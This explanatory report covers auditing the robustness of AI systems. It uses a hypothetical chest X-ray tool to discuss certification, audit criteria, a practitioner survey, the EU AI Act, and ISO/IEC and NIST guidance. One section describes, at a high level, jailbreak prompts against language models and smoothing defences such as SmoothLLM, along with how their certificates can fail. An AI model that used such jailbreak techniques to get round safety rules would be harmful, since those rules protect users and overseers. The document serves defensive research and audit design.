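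She should also check which classifier the hospital will receive. The certificate applies to g, but g has to run f many times for every patient, so a company might ship the faster f by itself. If it ships g, the hospital needs a plan for X-rays on which g declines to answer because no answer is clearly the most common. Cohen and colleagues' classifier declined on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker could also make g decline by altering an image, even if the change is within the certified radius.

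### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Proofs for language models are much less advanced. Ordinary smoothing adds small amounts of Gaussian noise to an input, which works for an X-ray but not for a sentence, because a sentence consists of separate words or pieces of words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a basic obstacle to applying the method to text. The output is also a long passage, so any proof first requires a definition of "the same output".

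The text classifiers in VNN-COMP avoid the difficulty by taking a language model's output as their input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a much smaller network uses to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's developers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. Solvers then tried to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning solver found counterexamples in 61% of cases. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and some real rewordings may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

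Researchers are also trying to verify language models directly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses CORA, another of the competition's solvers, which encloses the possible outputs of each layer in turn. The paper notes that solvers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. Bugs aside, such a solver's "verified" verdict is correct, but the solver may fail to verify a model that is robust.

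Other groups have adapted smoothing to text, as in *CluCERT* (2025). An earlier method, SmoothLLM, defends chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption against two kinds of attack and found that success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. It proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and derives a new certificate from it.

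The new assumption is more realistic, but the evidence for it comes from attacks already tried. A new jailbreak that survives spelling mistakes would break the assumption, and the certificate would no longer apply. Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not have this weakness because it covers every alteration within the radius.

Models that take images as well as text are easier to certify in one respect, because a tester can add Gaussian noise to the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports certified robustness against jailbreak-style attacks on such models. It notes that smoothing normally needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours. The paper also studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer samples.

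## The technical guidance an auditor needs

Suppose the X-ray company hands an auditor its test logs, noise results and robustness certificates, and asks her to confirm that the tool is robust. She can't do this yet, because an audit compares evidence with criteria, and "the tool is robust" becomes a criterion only once someone specifies the conditions, the threat model, the measure, the test method, the acceptance criterion and the date the finding expires.

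If nobody sets the criteria for robustness, the auditor can report that the company ran some tests, but that leaves the hospital unable to judge whether the results were good. Or she can set the criteria herself, in which case the hospital gets her personal view of what robustness should mean, and another auditor might disagree.

Two auditors could reach different verdicts even on the company's 90% claim, because it doesn't specify whether the score or its lower limit at 95% confidence has to reach 90%. A score of 275 out of 300 in the noise test is above 90%, but its lower limit is below 90%. One auditor could correctly pass the tool on the score, and another could correctly fail it on the lower limit.

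### What makes a criterion suitable

ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, requires auditors to establish that suitable criteria exist before they accept a job. The table applies the standard's five features of suitable criteria to the phrase "appropriately robust", which is close to the wording of the European Union's AI Act.

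| Feature | What a suitable criterion does | "Appropriately robust" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produces a result that helps the reader decide | The hospital cannot tell whether the result applies to its own scanners |
| Completeness | Covers everything that could change the reader's decision | It names no kind of noise and sets no limit on false alarms |
| Reliability | Leads different auditors to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | One auditor can pass a score of 275 while another fails it |
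| Neutrality | Is free from bias | The company can call whatever its tool achieves "appropriate" |
| Understandability | Lets the reader understand the conclusion | A radiologist may think of dark images and a security officer of tampering |

A precise criterion can also be unsuitable. Suppose the company promises 90% detection at a noise level far below anything a real scanner produces. The criterion is reliable, because any two auditors would agree on the result, but it is irrelevant to the hospital. It is also biased if the company chose the noise level to suit its product. The person who writes the criterion therefore needs to know about scanners and should have no stake in the result.

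### Making the X-ray claim auditable

The company could start with "our tool is robust" and add the missing items one at a time. All the figures below are invented.

1. Conditions. The tool must cope with noise that has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, the highest that hospital physicists have measured on scanners in use. The company's original wording, "up to the stated level", would also require tests at lower levels, because a neural network that copes with a lot of noise does not necessarily cope with less.
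2. Threat model. The claim covers random noise from scanners and assumes no attacker. The tester can therefore draw the noise at random, without having to search for the most damaging pattern.
3. Measure. The tester records the share of diseased cases that the tool flags and the share of healthy cases that it flags by mistake. She uses the cut-off that hospitals receive, since the company could otherwise lower it for the test and catch more disease. A case counts as diseased if a later CT scan confirmed it.
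4. Test method. The tester draws 300 diseased and 300 healthy X-rays at random, one per patient, from hospitals that supplied no training images. She adds the noise before any other processing and runs the complete product once.
5. Acceptance criterion. With 95% confidence, the tool flags at least 90% of diseased cases and at most 15% of healthy ones.
6. Expiry. The finding applies to version 4.2. It lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the company changes the model, the cut-off or the image processing.

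The auditor can now check the version number, the source of the images and the order of the processing steps, then compare two results with two limits. She no longer has to decide what robustness means, but she still needs judgement, for instance to decide whether the hospitals' archives allow a random draw.

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to begin with the claim rather than whatever test is available. They also want the necessary experts involved before the criteria are set, because problems are harder to fix once the audit plan is settled or testing has begun.

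The fifth item determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. With 300 diseased X-rays, a rule based only on the score requires 270 detections, while a rule based on the lower limit requires 279.

| Tool's true detection rate | Chance of passing if 270 are enough | Chance of passing if it needs 279 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 55% | Just under 5% |
| 92% | 91% | 30% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 95% |

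The lenient rule passes about one in six tools that detect only 88% of cases. The strict rule fails 70% of tools that detect 92%, even though they meet the claim. A larger test reduces both errors. With 3,000 diseased X-rays, a 92% tool would pass the strict rule about 98% of the time. An auditor can calculate these error rates, but choosing between the rules means weighing missed disease against the rejection of good tools. The people who set the criteria should make that choice before anyone sees the results.

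Expiry is harder to define for systems that change in less visible ways. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* that a developer can change what a language model is able to do without retraining it. For example, adding documentation for hacking software to the system prompt, the standing text placed before every user's request, might enable the model to help with attacks that it could not help with before. They argue that such a change could be large enough to justify a new audit. However, one practitioner in Owotogbe and colleagues' study cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change. The criteria therefore need to list the changes that end the finding.

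### Narrow claims and general ones

Researchers have pointed out the lack of such guidance for several years. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* said that techniques and best practices for auditing AI systems had not yet been established. It recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund outside audits.

It also gave the example of some developers who wanted to disclose how much computing power they had used but had no standard way to measure it, so outsiders could not compare the figures. Results from two X-ray companies could be just as hard to compare if both reported 92% detection "under noise" but one had used twice as much noise as the other.

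The report did suggest that auditors could build on assurance cases, which are already common in safety engineering. But an assurance case doesn't specify how much noise a chest X-ray tool should withstand, so someone with the relevant knowledge still has to supply that number.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also notes that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but that general ones tend to matter more to society. Better guidance cannot remove this tension. The X-ray claim became auditable partly because it was narrowed to exclude dark images, tilted patients and tampering, so verifying it does not fully answer the hospital's question of whether the tool would work on its patients.

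One answer is to audit several narrow claims together, perhaps for noise, brightness, contrast, blur and rotation, but each added test gives the tool another chance to fail. Suppose a tool detects 95% of diseased cases under each of these five conditions, and a tester applies the strict rule to a fresh set of 300 diseased X-rays for each one. The tool has about a 95% chance of passing each test, so it will fail at least one of them more than one time in five. Larger samples would reduce this risk but make the audit more expensive.

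### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues found no earlier study that set out requirements specifically for robustness audits, so in October 2026 they published their own list. They searched for studies published since 2019, kept 74 of the 2,890 records they found, and drew 43 requirements from those 74. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree" and 5.9% expressed disagreement.

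| Requirement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Adapt the assessment to the field of use | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Reassess repeatedly or when something changes | 83.6% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Use standardised robustness metrics | 82.8% | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Define the scope and the claim | 81.3% | 14.1% | 4.7% |
| Provide practical guidance for auditors | 75.8% | 17.2% | 7.0% |
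| Use training methods that improve robustness | 73.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% |

Standardised metrics drew more disagreement than any other requirement, although only 14 of the 128 respondents objected. The written comments help explain why, since many practitioners wanted common measures and terms to compare results but did not want everyone to have to use the same tools and methods. One worried that standards would hinder new evaluation methods, and also complained that practical guidance was missing.

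The requirement for practical guidance covers how to choose tests, thresholds and evidence, the guidance that the X-ray auditor lacks. It only just reached the 75% agreement that the researchers set as the threshold for "strongly supported". Most of the other raters were neutral. The ratings alone don't show whether they doubted the need for guidance or found the wording vague.

The low rating for training methods is easier to explain, since one practitioner objected to "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final list, the auditor assesses whether these methods made the system more robust but does not require developers to use them.

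Respondents also added a 44th requirement. Two of them pointed out that a system may depend on other companies' models, data or services, which the auditor may be unable to inspect. If the X-ray tool uses another laboratory's encoder, the auditor should identify it, consider what would happen if the laboratory changed it, and explain how her limited access restricts what she can conclude.

Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that standards bodies should not impose a single test, metric or threshold on all AI systems. They recommend common rules on how to define a claim, what minimum evidence to collect and when to reassess, and they want auditors to justify the remaining choices. This is compatible with the case for fixed criteria, since products need different limits but each audit still has to set its limit before it starts.

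Readers have good reasons not to rely too heavily on the ratings. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people, received 143 replies (8.31%) and excluded 15 of them. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Some of the guidance, such as that an audit should document its evidence, is also easy to agree with. The literature search covered only studies that mentioned practitioners or similar groups and used terms such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed technical work on robustness. The accounting firm Deloitte helped fund the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

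The biggest gap is that nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. The survey shows that practitioners find them sensible, but not that auditors who use them will catch more bad systems or agree with each other more often. To test this, Owotogbe and colleagues suggest having several auditors assess the same system and comparing their tests and conclusions. Some auditors could work without the requirements. The requirements also contain no acceptance criteria for any particular product, so even if they help, the X-ray auditor would still need someone to write the six items.

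### Tuning to the test

One objection to fixed criteria is that companies will try to pass the test and forget its purpose. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that numerical limits often become targets. If staying within a limit costs money, a company has a reason to stay only just within it.

Suppose the X-ray tool detects 95% of diseased cases under noise, and the company learns that the official minimum is 90%. It could redesign the tool to run on cheaper hardware and let detection fall to 92%. The tool would still meet the standard, but it would miss 80 of every 1,000 diseased cases instead of 50.

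One remedy is to publish the measured rates as well as the verdict. A hospital could then choose the 95% tool, and a company that let its performance slip would have to explain why. This works only if buyers read the figures, so the people who set the minimum should choose a level they would accept from every tool on the market, because some tools will only just meet it.

A company can also do well because it has seen the test. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers, but this access was not publicly known at the time. A developer can gain from such access without training on the questions, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. The published score would then overstate how well the model does on new problems.

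The X-ray standard can limit this by making the noise level, the measure and the acceptance criterion public, while the tester keeps the X-rays secret and draws new ones for each audit. Results become somewhat less comparable because two tools are no longer tested on identical images, but random selection and large samples keep the differences small.

The company could still train its tool on the published type of noise. If that noise closely resembles noise from real scanners, this helps patients, because the tool gets better at the job it will do in hospitals. Such training is harmful when the test noise is unrealistic, because the company then improves its score without improving the tool. The objection is therefore strongest against badly chosen tests, and standards writers should put more effort into comparing test images with real ones than into hiding the rules.

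Auditors also need a rule for reporting repeated attempts to pass. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should report a safety failure even if the company fixes it before release. Otherwise, a company can use the audit to find and fix faults, then publish only the final pass. A hospital would learn more from a report that the tool failed in March, the company retrained it, and it passed on new images in May than from the final pass alone.

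### Freezing weak methods

A second serious objection is that a standard written too early can give official approval to a poor test. If a regulator had adopted the usual adversarial attacks as the official method in 2018, it might have certified several defences that adaptive tests soon defeated. Certified companies would then have had less reason to look for better attacks.

Manheim and colleagues make this argument more broadly, expecting standards written today to be inadequate within a year or so because AI systems change so quickly. Within a year, ChatGPT switched underlying models and gained the ability to handle images. Developers and users also find new uses for existing models. Early safety checks on text-only models relied on the assumption that the models could not carry out multi-step projects. In 2023, people built programs such as AutoGPT that carried out such projects by linking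 several copies of a model together.

How long a robustness test stays valid depends on the claim it supports. Noise from X-ray scanners changes slowly, so a good noise test might last for years. A test of whether a chatbot resists jailbreaks may be out of date as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak, so it needs a much earlier expiry date.

Writers of standards can also keep their guidance useful for longer by stating a principle and giving the current test as an example of it. A principle such as "the tester must adapt the search to the defence" will outlast any particular attack program. Manheim and colleagues favour standards based on principles, partly because these let auditors use newer methods, but they accept that auditors will also need some rules and minimum requirements.

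Principles bring back part of the original problem, though. Two testers can both adapt their searches in good faith, but one may be much better at it, and an auditor who knows little about adversarial attacks would struggle to notice the difference.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board. In accounting, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board regularly issues guidance when companies and auditors face a question that the existing rules don't answer. Similarly, when someone breaks a standard robustness test, an AI board could withdraw the test, name a replacement and decide whether earlier findings still hold. Under the proposal, the board would be independent and involve AI companies, auditors, regulators and the public.

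The case for the board rests mainly on comparisons with accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn that companies may capture the process. They note that standards for digital securities have not kept pace with new applications, although NIST regularly updates its standards in related fields. They leave the board's funding and structure for others to negotiate. A board that was slow or depended on AI companies for funding could entrench weak tests, just as a fixed rule would.

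### Auditing before the standards exist

Waiting for good standards is also risky, because hospitals may already be using the tool. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, address this problem for catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems. They consider compliance audits ideal where possible, but inappropriate for now in many areas of AI governance because standards are still emerging. They therefore count evaluations, including risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities, as a form of auditing.

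An evaluator could take the same approach to the X-ray tool. She might report that it detects 96% of diseased cases when the noise is 2 grey levels, 92% at 5 and 81% at 10. She does not need an acceptance criterion for this. A hospital whose scanners produce little noise might be satisfied with the tool, while one with old portable machines might choose another.

Manheim and colleagues draw a comparison with finance. If auditors find that a company's debts exceed its assets, the company may be insolvent, but it hasn't failed the audit. The auditors' job is to establish the facts, and lenders can decide what to do about them. An AI evaluator can likewise report a weakness before anyone has agreed how much weakness is too much.

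An exploratory evaluation still needs most of the technical guidance. The evaluator has to state which noise she added, how she chose the X-rays and what she counted as a detection, or the hospital can't interpret the 92%. If a system has no well-established test, Owotogbe and colleagues want the auditor to say so rather than assume that a method designed for another kind of model will work.

The evaluator should also avoid writing that the tool "passed", because there was no standard to pass and a hurried buyer might mistake the word for approval.

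Exploratory results can also help set the eventual standard. If evaluators published figures like these for 20 X-ray tools, a standards board could see how much detection usually falls at each noise level. It might find that nearly every tool detects at least 90% of cases when the noise is 5 grey levels, and that none does at 10. The board would still have to decide how many missed cases are acceptable, but it would know which limits current tools can meet.

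## How far standards and laws supply the guidance

A law or technical standard could save the X-ray auditor from settling the criteria case by case if it specified whether she should examine the team's procedures or the tool's behaviour, how to test, and what result is good enough. The table shows how far the European Union's AI Act, a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, an international series of standards on neural networks, and a risk framework from NIST each specify these things. None of them sets a pass mark for a tool like this one.

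| Instrument | Process or property? | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Property | None specified | No figure |
| AI Act, Annex VI (the company assesses itself) | Both | None specified | None |
| AI Act, Annex VII (an outside body assesses) | Both | The outside body can demand tests or run its own | None |
| EN 18229-5, the planned European standard on robustness | Property, judging by its title | No draft yet | No draft yet |
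| Spain's robustness guide | Both | Worked examples | The company documents its own |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Property | Background on existing methods | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Property | Mathematical proof | The user defines what to prove |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Both | Several statistical tests | The user must set one before testing |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Both | The user chooses | The user chooses |

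### What the AI Act requires of the system

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its main product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices and AI that helps decide who gets a job or a university place. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. These requirements concern the product, but the Commission's impact assessment justified such requirements partly by their effect on conduct. The aim, as quoted by Nolte and colleagues, was that "substandard operators need to improve their procedures".

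Robustness was a new term in EU legislation, and the AI Act doesn't define it. Nolte and colleagues work out its meaning from two paragraphs of Article 15. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves. Engineers would call both robustness, but the Act classes the second as cybersecurity.

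Under the AI Act, a new scanner that changes how the X-ray tool's images look is a matter of robustness, while noise designed by an attacker is a matter of cybersecurity. A hospital told that the tool "meets the robustness requirement of the AI Act" therefore learns nothing about tampering. Nolte and colleagues add that the distinction is unclear in law too. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts accidental causes as cyberthreats, and a certificate under it can count as proof of compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

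The required level of robustness is just as unclear. Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Suppose the X-ray company could raise detection on noisy images from 92% to 93% by doubling its costs. It might reasonably stop at 92% under paragraph 1 but have to pay for the improvement under paragraph 4.

Nolte and colleagues treat the second phrase as a more exact statement of the first. They also point to other articles that soften it. The company must take account of the tool's purpose and the state of the art, and it may leave some risk if that risk is acceptable. For attacks, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard, since a company has less control over attackers than over its own faults.

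The reference to the state of the art lets an auditor judge a tool against its competitors. If competing tools detect 95% of cases on the same noisy images, the company will find it hard to defend a detection rate of 92%. But the auditor can make that comparison only if somebody has run the same test on all the tools, and the Act does not prescribe a test. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

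### How the choice of measure changes the result

Developers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls when conditions change, and the Act lets the company choose the accuracy measure. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may therefore look more robust under one measure than another.

The X-ray tool shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a tester has 2,000 X-rays, 100 of which show disease. On clean images, the tool flags 95 of the diseased cases and clears 1,710 of the 1,900 healthy ones. On noisy images, it clears the same number of healthy cases but flags only 75 of the diseased ones.

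| Measure | Clean images | Noisy images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all X-rays classified correctly | 90.25% | 89.25% | 1 point |
| Share of diseased cases flagged | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The company could truthfully report that noise lowers the tool's accuracy by one percentage point. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to explain how companies should choose the measure, and this example is a good reason to agree with them.

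The Act does not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle" either. Consistency could mean low variance, where a measure such as the detection rate stays close to its average over time. By that reading, a tool that detects 70% of cases every month is more consistent than one that moves between 91% and 97%. Training involves random numbers, so some variation is unavoidable, and someone also has to decide how much is too much.

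Article 15 applies to whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues interpret the article as requiring a separate assessment of each component, from which the assessor then derives a result for the system. That derivation needs caution because components that pass separately can still fail together. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components can depend on each other and suggest describing the whole evaluation formally. Testing the complete product would be a useful check on the derived result.

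### Who assesses conformity, and when they can run tests

Before selling a high-risk system, a company has to go through a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. The Act as adopted in 2024 contains two procedures for this assessment.

The Annex VI procedure is called internal control, and the company carries it out alone. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, including Article 15. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. No outsider reviews the result before the product goes on sale, and Annex VI specifies no tests.

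Under Annex VII, an outside organisation approved for the purpose, known as a notified body, assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Its powers grow as its doubts do:

1. It examines the documentation and, where it needs to, the data sets that the company used for training and testing.
2. If that leaves questions open, it can require more evidence or further tests from the company.
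3. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it carries out adequate tests itself.
4. It can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again. Annex VII therefore lets the notified body gather direct evidence but doesn't require it to. A notified body that finds the company's noise test convincing can approve the AI system without running its own.

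Most systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, go through internal control. Developers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has accepted as matching the law, and the Commission can issue common specifications in their place. Where neither exists, an outside body has to do the assessment, so the absence of a standard can change who checks a system as well as what they check.

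Medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation, but the AI Act adds the parts of Annex VII on documentation, data, tests and access to the model. A notified body assessing the X-ray tool could therefore run the noise test on it.

Suppose the notified body tests the tool, and it flags 275 of 300 diseased cases. The Act contains no figure to compare this with, but it requires the company to state, in the instructions for use, the levels of accuracy and robustness that it has tested and that users can expect. The notified body can compare its result with the company's stated 90%, though it would still have to choose between using the score and using its lower confidence limit. That comparison would show whether the company's statement was true, but not whether 90% is "appropriate" for detecting disease. A company that stated only 70% would pass much more easily.

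### The missing European standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this sort of detail. They are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. This presumption takes effect some time after a standard is published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each published standard against the Act, then submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal.

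Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards in a joint committee, and the work is late. The original deadline was April 2025 and the second was August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

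The draft European standard that mattered most for robustness was prEN 18229-2, "AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Accuracy and robustness". It seemed nearly ready for public consultation in early 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group's final version was about to go to the Commission.

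The plan had changed by the summer. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists three parts of the framework, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The part on transparency is now prEN 18229-2. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the register of the German standards institute, DIN, says that a new project for a Part 5 on robustness began on 4 August 2026, and lists no draft. DIN gives the same starting date for a Part 4 on accuracy.

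The registers contain no explanation for the change, but the committee appears to have taken accuracy and robustness out of Part 2 and given each its own project. DIN still lists the Part 2 draft under its old title, although the abstract is about transparency, so an auditor should read the abstract before ordering the draft.

It is hard to say when Part 5 will be ready. DIN dates the start of the Part 2 project to September 2025 and its draft to January 2027, 16 months later. If Part 5 took as long, its draft would appear around December 2027, with public comments, revision and the Commission's review still to come. It could go faster, since the committee may be able to reuse what it wrote on robustness for Part 2.

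### Standards for process and security are further ahead

By July 2026, CEN and CENELEC had already published EN 18286, a standard for a company's procedures that covers quality management systems for the purposes of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 will not fill that role, since ETUC reports that nobody intends to harmonise it under the Act. The draft of EN 18286 attracted 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support from national members in the consultation that closed in January 2026.

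Because of this order of events, an auditor in Europe will, for a while at least, have an official text on how the X-ray company should manage quality but none on how well its tool should cope with noise. This creates some risk for the hospital that assessments will concentrate on the quality system.

Auditors get more guidance on attacks than on noise. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, available in English since June 2026, covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. According to the summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard offers "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. Such criteria would help an auditor a good deal, though not with a claim about scanner noise, and the word "given" suggests that someone else still has to set the goal.

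### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for AI in the listed sensitive areas and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The August 2028 date would normally apply to the X-ray tool because it is a medical device.

Missing standards were a large part of the stated reason. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The proposal also cited delays in appointing national authorities and notified bodies, which assess products. Without a notified body, a company can't get its product assessed by one, even if a good standard exists.

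The postponement gives the committee more time but doesn't guarantee a robustness standard by the new dates. If there is none in August 2028, Article 15 will still apply to the X-ray tool. The company will have to justify its own test and threshold, and the notified body will have to judge that justification with little official guidance.

### Spain's interim guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a series of guides to use in the meantime. The robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), came out of a pilot in which companies, regulators and experts tried out the Act's requirements together. It is not legally binding, and its December 2025 revision is already out of date in naming prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

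The guide divides robustness into testable properties. Stability means that small changes in the input leave the output the same, or change it only in a controlled way. Sensitivity concerns how far an output may move, and the guide's example is an insulin pump whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's limits. Stability is the natural property to test in a tool that either flags an X-ray or doesn't, while sensitivity would suit one that measures the size of a tumour.

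One of the guide's two running examples is software that detects false reports, such as a complaint about something that never happened. The developers fear that a stray keyword could tip a true complaint into the false category, where nobody would deal with it properly. The test goes like this:

1. Select equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false.
2. Assemble a broad collection of Spanish words.
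3. Make new versions of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of its words, using words from the collection.

The developers can then compare how the system classifies the originals and the altered versions. In a complaint of 100 words, five would change.

This is far more useful to an auditor than the phrase "as resilient as possible", because she can repeat the test. But the steps fix the size of the change and set no limit on how many complaints may switch category before the system fails. Random replacement could also remove the "not" from "he did not threaten me", and a system that then changed its answer might be right to do so. A tester would need people to read a sample of the altered complaints before counting every switch as a fault.

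AESIA also stresses that a system should be able to stop safely when it can't work reliably, which the Act's introductory recitals mention as a possible safeguard. The X-ray tool might refuse any image with more noise than the company had tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the detection rate ambiguous. Suppose the tool refuses 30 of 300 noisy X-rays that show disease and flags 256 of the other 270. It has detected 95% of the cases it read and 85% of all cases. If a radiologist promptly reads every refused image, the 95% figure may be fairer. The criteria should specify in advance which figure counts.

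### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report that gives background on existing assessment methods, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). An auditor can use it to learn what tests exist, but not as an audit criterion.

Part 2 covers formal methods, which use solvers to produce mathematical proofs. According to Genorma, it explains how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties. The user first has to specify how the network should respond to a change, so the X-ray company would still decide how large a change the proof has to cover.

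Part 3 is about statistical methods and comes closest to what the X-ray auditor needs. The draft by ISO/IEC (2025) was open for an international ballot until late April 2026, so details may have changed since. It covers the life of a system from first plans to retirement, and much of it consists of duties that a process auditor could check:

- At the outset, the developers specify the changes the system should withstand, how they will measure robustness, and a justified threshold.
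- Before release, they test each kind of change separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. A dark X-ray with noise could defeat a tool that copes with darkness and noise alone, since the disease is fainter and the noise is as strong as ever.
- When they install the network on different hardware, they take account of any change in its arithmetic.
- In use, they regularly collect representative data and test the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

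The draft also separates robustness within the system's intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise is a problem within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they use it in Austria, but doesn't make it a product for that country. Similarly, the X-ray company could test its tool on images of children if it had designed the tool for adults.

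### Setting a threshold under Part 3

The draft describes five families of methods. Two of them, one based on estimating the smallest change that would alter a decision and one on the geometry of the network's output, are suitable only for comparing networks. An auditor should not accept a good score from either as proof that the X-ray tool is robust. The other three end in a verdict:

| Method | What the tester measures | When the system counts as robust |
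|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in performance between normal and altered conditions | The fall is below the threshold |
| Direct test | The share of test cases that fail, for instance because the output changed | The share is below the threshold |
| Reliability estimate | The probability that the system violates the robustness property | The probability is below the threshold |

In each case the developers must set the threshold before the assessment. They should base it on the task, the context of use, existing knowledge and good practice. The ISO/IEC standard gives no numerical thresholds, which is understandable because it has to cover systems as different as speech recognisers and medical devices.

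The verdicts do not always give buyers the information they want. Suppose the X-ray company sets a maximum drop of five percentage points in the detection rate. A tool that drops from 99% to 93% would fail even though it meets the 90% claim, while one that drops from 92% to 88% would pass even though it misses the claim.

The direct test has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't check whether the tool's answers are correct. A tester can add noise to X-rays and count how often the tool changes its answer. This saves the cost of confirmed diagnoses, but a tool that never changes its answers gets a perfect score even if it misses diseased cases.

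The draft's timing rule also leaves developers some room to choose a threshold that their tool already meets. If they set no threshold at the outset, they must define one during development, taking account of a baseline measurement of performance. A company that had already measured 92% could then settle on 91%. The threshold would still predate the formal assessment, so an auditor who compared only those two dates would find nothing wrong. The auditor should also ask when the company first measured the tool's performance, and read the written justification that the draft requires. A study of how many missed cases radiologists catch on a second look would justify the threshold better than the fact that the tool meets it.

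Even with these gaps, Part 3 would give the auditor much more than Article 15 does. She could hold the company to a documented set of conditions, a recognised kind of test and a dated threshold with a stated reason. Someone who understands chest X-rays would still have to judge whether the reason for the threshold is sound.

### NIST's framework

American guidance also leaves the numbers to the user. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It recommends that organisations document their test data, measures and tools, measure performance under conditions similar to actual use, and show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. It also recommends that they record how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. The X-ray company, for example, might note that its tests included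 no portable scanners.

Following these recommendations would produce both process evidence and direct evidence. But NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so a company could follow the framework carefully and still release a tool that detects 80% of diseased cases. To call that a failure, the auditor would need a threshold from elsewhere, such as the contract with the hospital or the company's advertising.

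## Reaching one audit conclusion from records, tests and access

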